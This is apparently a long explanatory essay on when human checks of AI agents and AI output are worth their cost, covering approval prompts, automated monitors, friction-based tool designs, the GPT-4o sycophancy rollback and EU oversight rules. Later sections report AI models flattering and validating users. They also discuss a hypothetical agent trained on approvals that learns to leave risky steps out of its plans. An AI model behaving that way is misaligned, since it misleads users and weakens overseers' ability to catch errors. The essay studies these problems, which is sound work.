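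Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends time on it, but the advice benefits only those who would otherwise have become victims. Herley's clearest example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away a password. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim lost 10 hours sorting it out, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as it would save even if it stopped every attack.

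Browser warnings about security certificates, which are meant to prove that a website is genuine, did even worse. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so nearly all the warnings were about legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match the site's name.

Herley argues that the people who write security advice treat users' time as free and justify their demands by the worst possible harm, when the average harm is much smaller. He accepts that strong passwords are better than weak ones and says he is not encouraging people to ignore security policies.

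The 0.37% phishing figure is the share of people caught while others were already taking some care, and it could rise if everyone stopped. The calculation is therefore a better argument against asking people for another minute a day than against the precautions they already take.

Zhong and colleagues describe users of AI agents who make a similar choice, accepting the risk of running agents without approval prompts rather than answering hundreds per session.

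### Who bears the loss?

The main reply to Herley is that the person who skips a check often does not bear the consequences. In his own example, American banks refunded most victims of online fraud, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Herley counts this as another reason for customers to ignore security advice. But a refund only moves the loss to the bank, so skipping a precaution can make sense for a customer and still leave customers and banks worse off overall.

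Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes, but somebody else will have to deal with the errors. The effort this takes can multiply if the work has many readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

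Even a careful worker who judges the AI correctly can harm an employer by skipping a check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success gains the worker 8 points and the employer 14, while failure loses them 6 and 12.

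Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 3 points off the worker's payoff, because of the effort, and 0.9 points off the employer's. Suppose also that the worker spots too few of the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Giving the task to the AI then raises the worker's payoff from 1.5 to 3.1 but cuts the employer's from 6.6 to 4.9. These illustrative numbers show that the worker's and employer's interests can conflict, but not how often they do.

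The same problem can lead to too much checking. A company that adds a prompt to its software does not pay for the time users spend answering it. Herley valued one hour of every online American adult's time at a total of $2.6 billion, based on twice the minimum wage.

### The break-even condition

A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the chance that the check catches a harmful action, L is the average loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of checking. Herley uses a condition of the same form. To decide whether a check is worthwhile for everyone, L has to include losses that fall on other people.

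The following example applies the condition to approval prompts. It makes five assumptions:

- The user spends 10 seconds on each prompt.
- Their time is worth $60 an hour, so each check costs about 17 cents.
- One action in 1,000 is harmful.
- Catching a harmful action prevents the whole loss.
- The user never refuses a harmless action.

At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the check is worth making only if the average harmful action would cost more than about $1,225. If a person could match auto mode's 89% catch rate in 10 seconds, that threshold would fall to about $187. An automated check takes none of a person's time, and if it cost one cent per action, the threshold would be about $11.

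The table shows how large the average loss must be for a 10-second check to be worthwhile. The 5% column uses the testers' catch rate after 50 or more prompts.

| Share of actions that are harmful | 5% caught | 13.6% caught | 89% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $333 | $123 | $19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,333 | $1,225 | $187 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $33,333 | $12,255 | $1,873 |

If the user can undo a bad edit in a minute, the loss is about a dollar, and the check isn't worth doing in any of the cases in the table. It could be worth doing in almost all of them if the agent might delete a company's only copy of its customer records.

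If harmful actions become a tenth as common, the break-even loss becomes ten times as large. It also rises as the testers tire, from about $980 at their early catch rate of 17% to more than three times that after 50 prompts.

A slower check can be a better use of time than a quick one. Suppose a user catches 89% of harmful actions by reading each command for a full minute. Each check then costs a dollar and is worth making once the average loss exceeds about $1,124. The threshold is slightly higher for a 10-second glance that catches 13.6%. A loss large enough to justify a glance may therefore also justify a proper reading.

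### Rare, large losses

The average loss can depend almost entirely on events that most users never see. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and 99 in 100 harmful actions cost $50 while the other costs $500,000. The average loss per harmful action is about $5,050. Even if checks catch 13.6% of harmful actions, each 17-cent check prevents about 69 cents of losses on average. Without the $500,000 losses, it would prevent less than one cent.

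Someone who answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days would have about a 78% chance of not encountering a $500,000 mistake that year. After a year without one, they might reasonably conclude that the checks were a waste of time. But a company with 100 such employees should expect the agent to attempt about 25 of these mistakes a year.

Herley is right that the worst case must be weighted by how likely it is before it can justify a precaution. But the average loss can understate the danger to a small business that would not survive the worst case. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should confirm an agent's steps, but it considers only the time involved. It suggests that future versions of the model consider requiring checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate people think the agent is.

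A user also needs a long record to show that serious errors are rare enough to ignore. In one of Lijo's examples, it takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if nobody catches it. Checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the AI is that reliable, the user would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind in a row and find no errors. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 drafts contain an error, they would need about 3,000 error-free drafts.

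In this model, overestimating the AI's reliability leads to a larger loss than underestimating it. If the AI makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts, a user who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of their own time per task, but the missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A user who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses seven minutes.

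### False alarms

The break-even condition leaves out the disruption caused by blocking harmless actions. Anthropic's published figures for auto mode show how much this can matter. A fast first filter, used alone, would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage to review flagged actions reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%.

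Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that each false alarm wastes five minutes, worth $5. Over 1,000 actions, the filter alone would raise about 85 false alarms, costing $425, while the two stages together would raise about four, costing $20. The filter alone would catch more harmful actions, but that would justify the extra false alarms only if the average harmful action cost more than about $3,900.

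Five minutes is a reasonable guess for a check that makes the agent wait for a person. It is probably too high for auto mode, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job after a block.

False alarms also give people a reason to ignore real ones. In this example, about one in 92 of the filter's alarms would be real, compared with about one in six for the two stages together. Someone who had to respond to every alarm from the filter would soon learn to expect nothing wrong, as people did with certificate warnings.

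### The drug-interaction alert

A hospital trial published in 2010 shows that a safeguard can change behavior as intended and still create a new danger. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The hospitals' ordering software already warned about the combination, but doctors see so many warnings that they often ignore them.

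Brian Strom and colleagues made the alert nearly compulsory. According to Penn Medicine, where Strom worked, the alert blocked the order unless the clinician went through a deliberately inconvenient procedure to certify that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the new group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group.

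After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the new alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

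The success rate could not reveal this problem, because a dropped order counted as a success even if the patient needed the drug. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals still receive both drugs, and Strom says the combination is sometimes justified, as it is for some patients with HIV. A doctor treating such a patient has a good reason to want to get past the alert.

The trial does not show whether the alert did more harm than good. At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The new alert stopped roughly 85 more. Assuming a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert was worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of those additional orders would have led to such a bleed. This estimate is rough because clinicians could still reorder the drug after 10 minutes and one patient could set off several alerts.

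### Do people check more when checking is cheap?

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, at least in simple tasks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the route instead of solving the maze.

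Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right," worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they also took a lot of work to follow. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a route that changed color after it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

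People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up more pay for the highlighted route when the maze was harder. They were also willing to give up more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than something people can't avoid. People may dislike mental effort but still make it when little is needed or the reward is large enough. But a route through a wall is an unusually obvious mistake, and the stakes in the study were low. The comparison between highlighted and written routes is also weaker than the others, because the researchers recruited the people with written directions separately instead of assigning everyone at random.

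Later research suggests that higher stakes do not always make people more cautious. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could ask an AI almost never declined to answer a question. Paying them for accuracy improved their answers but did not make them significantly more willing to say they did not know.

Skipping checks can also look sensible to someone who has a wrong belief about the AI. Lijo had an AI model check briefs that another AI model had drafted from company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. The experiment involved no people, and the instructions spelled out the costs,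 so it doesn't show how often workers make this mistake.

The maze studies may also give too hopeful a picture of checking difficult work. The largest mazes were the hardest to solve, but the highlighted route made the answer easy to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that in AI-assisted research, the tasks most worth handing over are also the hardest to verify. Reviewing a 200-line script can take more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the logic before judging it. A researcher who skips that review may be responding to effort just as the maze participants did, but has no highlighted route to make a mistake easy to see.

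## Which designs keep the protection with less resistance?

People skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth, so a designer who wants to keep a check can try to make it easier or more useful. Researchers have explored four ways to do this. A tool can end the friction once the user has done some of the work, show the user choices the AI made without asking, move checks to before or after the AI's work, or interrupt only when a mistake is likely or would be serious. So far there is better evidence that people tolerate these designs than that the designs catch errors.

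### Friction that ends when the user has contributed

A fixed delay makes users wait equally long whether they spend the time thinking hard about the task or looking at their phone. Engage-to-Unlock, the writing tool that Google DeepMind researchers tested in *Who Thinks First?*, replaces the delay with a condition the user can meet. At first, the AI will discuss the task and help the user develop ideas, but it will not write the text. Once the user's draft states a position and gives at least one argument for it, the AI becomes an ordinary chatbot that will write on request. A second AI model checks whether the draft qualifies, and a ring on the screen fills as the user gets closer.

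The 398 participants each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, another had a standard chatbot, and a third had Engage-to-Unlock. A fourth group had the same tool without the contribution rule. For each person in that group, the AI was due to start writing after the same delay as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the person had written.

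Afterwards, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Copied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | n/a | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
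| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages found | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| "Disrupted the flow of my writing" (1 to 7) | n/a | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.12 |

People using Engage-to-Unlock sent more than twice as many prompts as people using the standard chatbot and copied much less of the AI's text. They reported more effort (5.15 versus 4.47 out of 7), but their ratings of frustration and disruption did not differ significantly. They spent about five minutes longer on the essay and five minutes less on the passages, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total.

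Engage-to-Unlock was better received than the six restrictions in Chen and Gero's study, all of which raised frustration. This may be because it always offers some help and holds back only the drafting. It may also be because each person used only one version of the tool, whereas Chen and Gero's participants could compare each restriction with the ordinary chatbot.

The extra prompts may not reflect extra thought. A chatbot that doesn't write the text gives users less in each reply, so they may need more replies to get what they want. But 98 of the 107 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group unlocked the writing mode and only 46 of them then used it, so many seem to have had little need for it by then.

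Engage-to-Unlock did not make its users better at finding errors. Their overall accuracy was comparable to the other groups', and the published rates imply that they found 49% of the flawed passages, the same as people who had used the standard chatbot. When they noticed a flaw, they were more likely to identify correctly whether it lay in the evidence or the reasoning (90%, compared with 78%). But the difference was not significant when the researchers counted all the flawed passages, including the ones people missed.

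The passages were also separate from the essays, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch an error in AI text they were about to use themselves.

*Who Thinks First?* suggests that people judged the passages faster because they had already worked through the material. If so, the people with no AI should have been fast too, since they had done all the work themselves. But they took 21 minutes, about as long as the people with the standard chatbot.

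It is also unclear how much the contribution rule adds to a simple delay. Of the 94 people in the copied-delay group, 34 never received the unlock. Twelve finished before it was due, eight were given the schedule of someone who never unlocked the writing mode, and a timer fault prevented it for the other 14. They had less AI text to copy, which probably lowered the group's average copying rate, so the similar rates don't prove that the rule was useless. The researchers also recruited this group later, so it may have differed from the others from the start.

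The copied delay does show that a timer is a poor guide to whether someone has started thinking. When the writing mode opened for the other 60 people, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

People might resist the rule more in ordinary work. The experiment blocked pasting from other windows, but an employee who wants a finished draft can open a different chatbot. The rule also takes very little effort to follow, because a user can state a position and one argument in two sentences. That may be why people tolerate it, and they might resist a stricter rule more.

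### Showing choices the agent made unasked

Users leave things out of their requests, and an agent has to fill the gaps. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent uses the price for state residents, but not all of the children are residents. The teacher can check the price against the aquarium's website and still miss the problem, because the price is correct for the request as written.

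An agent that asked about every gap would interrupt people constantly. Letting users read its steps afterwards is not enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants wanted to see the other paths the agent could have taken.

To answer Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions, users had to look for the AI's unstated choices themselves. Two studies from 2026 tested tools that point out those choices.

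Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside an agent's chat window (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*). While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user did not specify, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Users can discuss them in a separate chat that cannot change the agent's work.

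The 16 participants, all from a large technology company, each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made promotional videos and half built small web tools. With Sidecar, the median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of rose from 4.0 to 6.0 out of 7, and the median for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0.

People did not seem to resent the extra thinking, although a workload questionnaire alone would have made Sidecar look like a burden. They felt less distracted and more involved, and one said, "I was less annoyed because I was having more fun." They spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35% without Sidecar.

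Sidecar has an advantage over most friction because it uses time that people already spent waiting for the agent. The typical wait was just over a minute, too short to get much else done. Sidecar is also easy to ignore. Participants opened 45 of its 112 suggestions, dismissed only five, and left the rest alone. In interviews before the study, one person predicted that a more prominent panel would provoke the reaction "don't tell me what to do."

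Some of the extra thinking was unwelcome. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were following up the last one. A designer wanted to know why the agent had chosen a particular font, but she got suggestions about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent.

While the agent was still working, six participants noticed decisions they did not want, and one of them realized they wanted a different game from the one it was building. But the researchers planted no errors and did not grade the finished work, so the study can't show how much protection Sidecar gives. Each task lasted only about 15 minutes, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The researchers also did not test the panel's parts separately, so the separate chat may have helped more than the list of decisions. Users can also easily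 ignore the panel, in which case it cannot help them, just as most users of the contrastive chatbot skipped its quizzes.

The University of Washington's *Agentic Path Maps* measured people's conclusions as well as their reactions. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered two research questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. They estimated the answer to each question before and after seeing the analyses.

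Seeing the alternatives made people rely much less on the extreme result. Their weight of advice, which measures how far they moved towards that result on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.28 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41). The standardized effect was -0.63, which is large for a study of this kind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this less overreliance, although the extreme analysis was defensible rather than wrong.

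People took 138 seconds longer to review the display and rated the material as more complex. Two-thirds still preferred it to the single analysis. Some said it gave them more control, and one liked being able to think critically about why the agent might choose each method.

Few people would have found the alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what people would do next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific change to the analysis. One person wanted to try a different approach but could not think of any. A tool that only told these users to check the agent's work would probably have achieved little.

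The benefit may be smaller in practice. An agent will not always pick the most extreme of nine analyses, and when it picks one near the middle, showing the alternatives corrects less. Some participants also dealt with the conflicting results by settling on the middle one, which the display always included. On average, participants' certainty in their answer barely fell, even though the analyses contradicted one another. They avoided the extreme result but may not have understood why the results differed.

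The alternatives also came from a set that human experts had prepared. A real agent would have to produce its own, and it might leave out the one that matters. A list of ticket options that did not mention residency would not help the teacher. A longer list may not help either, because nine analyses had no clear advantage over three.

### Checking before or after the agent works

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using it. An AI model classified what each writer cared about, which part of the agent the post concerned, and whether the writer got what they wanted.

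The people posting were not generally hostile to oversight. They got what they wanted in 68% of posts about approvals and other points where a person steps in, compared with 55% of all posts. But in posts where the main consequence was the work of supervising the agent, the figure was only 29%. It is low partly because few people would post to say that supervision was no trouble.

Ma and colleagues think users' resistance to a check depends on its timing. Users praised limits they had set in advance and records they could read afterwards. One user let an agent prepare outgoing messages under the single rule that "nothing sends without a human." Another switched to a display that showed each of the agent's actions and called it "a huge sanity saver."

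Requests that arrived while the agent was working drew more complaints. One user asked how to stop a computer from repeatedly seeking permission "to do things I am asking it to do." Another ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where "the approval dialogs never actually appear," and had to keep a browser window open to authorize each step. The first user objected to being asked about a decision already made and the second to having no convenient way to answer, but neither objected to making a decision.

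Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that approvals last as long as the user intended, and that approval requests arrive through the chat app the user already uses. Moving requests to the chat app carries little risk. Longer-lasting approvals could weaken protection if they are too broad, as with the Claude Code users whose standing rules allowed almost any command. If a user approved emails to one client about one invoice, the agent could send them without asking each time, but would still have to ask before writing to anyone else.

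A limit that the software enforces also works when the user is not paying attention, so approval fatigue cannot weaken it. One OpenClaw user set an alert for when a message used 40,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, but usage still went above 100,000. A fixed ceiling would have stopped the spending instead of reporting it. Another user ran the agent on a rented server so that it could not reach their personal files. But people can set limits only on problems they foresee, and the teacher would not have thought to write a rule about residency.

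Checking only at the end can also waste time. Suppose an agent takes ten one-minute steps and goes wrong at step three in one job out of five. On a bad job, a user who checks at the end needs eight steps redone, while one who checks after step five needs only three redone. The earlier check saves five minutes on a bad job, or one minute per job on average. It is worth adding if it takes less than a minute, including the time needed to get back to other work. *When Should Users Check?* schedules confirmations using a model based on this kind of reasoning.

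Checking an action afterwards is too late if nobody can undo it, as with sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The rule that "nothing sends without a human" interrupts the agent only once, just before a mistake would be out of the user's control.

The posts are better evidence of what annoys people than of what protects them. The contrast between limits, records and requests comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts, not from all 73,093 posts. The writers were early adopters, and some may have posted many times. The posts also can't show how many errors each kind of check caught. Someone who is asked to approve every outgoing message may like the arrangement and still approve them all without reading them.

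### Interrupting only where errors are likely or costly

A tool can annoy people less by asking for a check only when it is likely to be worthwhile. It has to estimate the chance of harm and the possible loss for each action instead of relying on an average. Suppose a check takes 17 cents' worth of the user's time and catches half of all harmful actions. If one in 100 file renamings goes wrong and costs $1 to fix, checking each one prevents half a cent of losses on average. If one in 1,000 mass emails to customers goes wrong and costs $5,000, checking each one prevents $2.50. The tool should ask about the email but not the renaming, even though the email is ten times less likely to go wrong.

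Designers can often judge the possible loss in advance, for example by listing the actions that users cannot undo. The chance of an error is harder to judge, because the tool has to recognize when the AI is likely to be wrong.

One possible signal is the model's own uncertainty. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a way to estimate a language model's uncertainty about each passage it writes from its internal activity, so that readers can verify only the doubtful claims. Another signal is inconsistency. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and proposes software that would find and highlight such inconsistencies.

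A tool could also use a model's record on similar tasks. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped questions and found sizable groups on which a language model often failed. Teaching people these patterns helped them predict when the model would be wrong, but the study found no similar benefit for the accuracy of people and the model working together. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on better automatic ways to find such patterns.

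The user's behavior might also show when a check is needed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examines how people used a chatbot's answers after false information was planted in them. A person who relies too heavily on the AI may skim a reply and paste all of it, while a more careful person reads it closely and copies only the relevant parts. A tool could add a check when it detects skimming and wholesale pasting. But people who relied too much also kept going back to the AI's replies, which a tool could easily mistake for careful checking.

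Highlighting is about the mildest way to act on these signals, because readers can ignore it, but it can still mislead them. In an experiment for *HoT* (2025), people checked an AI's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some answers had highlights that linked the AI's reasoning to the facts it used from the question. The highlights made checking faster but also made people more likely to accept the answer. *HoT* also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time and effort while poor ones made people less accurate.

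Those highlights marked support for an answer, so the experiment did not directly test marking doubtful passages. Marking doubt could falsely reassure readers in a different way, because they may assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* warns about this risk. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's repeated answers assign the lowest uncertainty to false claims that the model makes every time, so they are least likely to mark its most confident errors.

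Suppose a long document contains 50 errors, and someone who reads all of it quickly would catch 20 of them. With highlights, the same reader concentrates on the marked passages, catching 80% of the errors there and none elsewhere. If the tool marks 35 of the errors, the reader catches 28, and probably in less time. If it marks only 20, the reader catches 16, fewer than without highlights. In this example, the tool has to mark more than half of the errors to improve on a quick reading.

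A company can estimate how many errors its tool misses by having people check a random sample of the unmarked passages. This would bring back some friction, since it takes hundreds of error-free checks to show that errors are rare.

The same danger applies to approval prompts. A user who sees only a few may assume that the tool has dealt with every other risk. In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not make people more careful with the ones that remained. Showing fewer prompts can still save time, and automatic checks can cover some of the remaining actions, but designers should not count on users being more careful.

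Of the experiments so far, *AI Watchdog* comes closest to a successful test of well-aimed friction, because its dismissable warnings appeared only when a monitoring program detected manipulation. But no group got the same number of warnings at random moments, so some of the benefit may have come just from reminding people to be careful.

Tools could also adapt to the person. *Drag or Traction* calls for friction that responds to the user's state as they work, and suggests that the AI share the effort by helping to interpret its difficult output. Chen and Gero think that useful friction sometimes became frustrating because their restrictions were too rigid, and suggest letting people adjust the restrictions over time.

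Adapting to what people want can conflict with protecting them. If a tool reduced friction whenever someone resisted, the designer in *Drag or Traction* who rejected all friction would soon have none. A tool could instead let users choose the form of a check, such as a question or a list of alternatives, while keeping some check on any action that could do serious harm.

Chen and Gero point out that motivated users can get around most friction. Designers could make it harder to avoid, like an alarm clock that runs away from its owner, or look for friction that people would choose to leave on. To test this, Chen and Gero suggest giving people friction they can switch on and off, then watching when they use it over days or weeks.

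## Who removes checks that users dislike, and who keeps them?

Companies decide which checks their AI tools include, partly by measuring what users like. This can lead them to drop a useful check, or to train a model that never raises a doubt. But regulators and employers can require a check whether or not users want it.

### How ratings shape a model

Training largely determines whether an AI model answers at once or asks a question first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then scores responses the model writes itself and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

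Before a full release, OpenAI tests the new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the model.

These measures can penalize a model for asking questions, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for help, and ten of them leave out something important. A model that answers at once gets those ten wrong, but only two people notice, so 98 are satisfied. A model that asks a question first gets all 100 right but annoys five people who had left nothing out, so 95 are satisfied. The first model gets the higher rating despite its ten mistakes. The second would get the higher rating if everyone discovered those mistakes before giving a rating.

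The same applies to a model that disagrees with the user or admits doubt. Disagreement can make someone reconsider before acting, as friction does, though it isn't strictly friction because it need not add a step. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models often sound confident by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so users already get few signs that an answer needs checking.

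### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the episode does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

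OpenAI's decision to release the update shows more clearly how ratings can override a warning. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later called this "the wrong call."

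The trial users may have reported their reactions accurately. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Someone can enjoy a flattering reply and still come to distrust a chatbot that praises everything. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it decided to act, so users may have helped to get the update withdrawn as well as released.

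OpenAI then promised that someone would have to approve the model's behavior before each launch, and that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even if users' ratings were good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. Here an employer made review compulsory after a serious mistake, but OpenAI announced the change only a week after the release, too soon to know whether it would stop the next bad update.

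### How people rate an AI that agrees with them

An experiment published the following year suggests that the trial users' reaction was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

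The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots endorsed what the person had done, and the others disapproved. People rated the quality of the agreeable chatbot's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and trusted it more. Their stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher.

Participants who received sycophantic advice also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

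Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." People cannot give a chatbot a lower rating for flattery they mistake for an impartial opinion, or a safeguard a higher one for preventing an error that nobody noticed.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that the market is unlikely to fix it. Their experiments support the claim about incentives better than the claim about the market. Participants said they would return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did. OpenAI also withdrew its sycophantic model within days, before any regulator required it to.

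The researchers also compared only approval with disapproval. They left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore do not show that people prefer flattery to a useful question or a mildly expressed doubt.

### Questions that people have a use for

By asking a question, an AI can get information it could not have guessed. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studies a chatbot that helps people think through major life decisions. The chatbot sorts their thoughts into feelings and values, practical constraints, and past experience. If someone concentrates on one of these, it normally treats the others as neglected and changes the subject.

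For the experiment, the researchers made the chatbot stop and ask first. It described the pattern it had found, then asked whether the user recognized it, what might explain it, and what they wanted to explore next. This happened 232 times among 62 people. In 64 cases, people said they had deliberately focused on what mattered most to them, so changing the subject could have taken them away from it. Users rejected the chatbot's description of the pattern in only nine cases.

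These answers show why asking can help, but not whether people enjoyed being asked. The participants were also in the middle of a major decision and had agreed to reflect on it, so they may have been more patient than someone who wants a quick email drafted.

Most of the people interviewed about AI plans wanted questions in their everyday tools. A company could offer such questions as an optional study or review mode, which would please users like them without lowering anyone else's ratings. But the mode would protect only the people who turned it on and used it, and users of the contrastive chatbot skipped most of its quizzes.

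### When approvals become training data

Users give another kind of feedback each time they approve or refuse an AI agent's action. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies could make agents harder to oversee by treating approvals as a sign of success.

Suppose an agent can describe a plan in 20 lines that include a risky step, or in six lines that omit it. Users approve the long version 80% of the time and the short one 95% of the time. If the developer trains the agent to win approval, it will learn to write the short version. Users will then have more trouble seeing mistakes, and their approvals will become even less informative.

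Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not report a case of it, but the conditions for it exist. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, so a developer who trained on those approvals would learn little about which actions were good. An agent might also learn which failures users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to compare approvals with independent evidence of how well people review.

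A company can also have a good reason, beyond user complaints, to remove a disliked check. When Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, it had evidence that the prompts caught few dangerous commands.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Legal duties can keep a check in place when the market would not. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to:

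- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's output;
- stay alert to automation bias and overreliance;
- intervene in what the system does;
- override, reverse or disregard its output.

These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into products, according to the law firm VdA.

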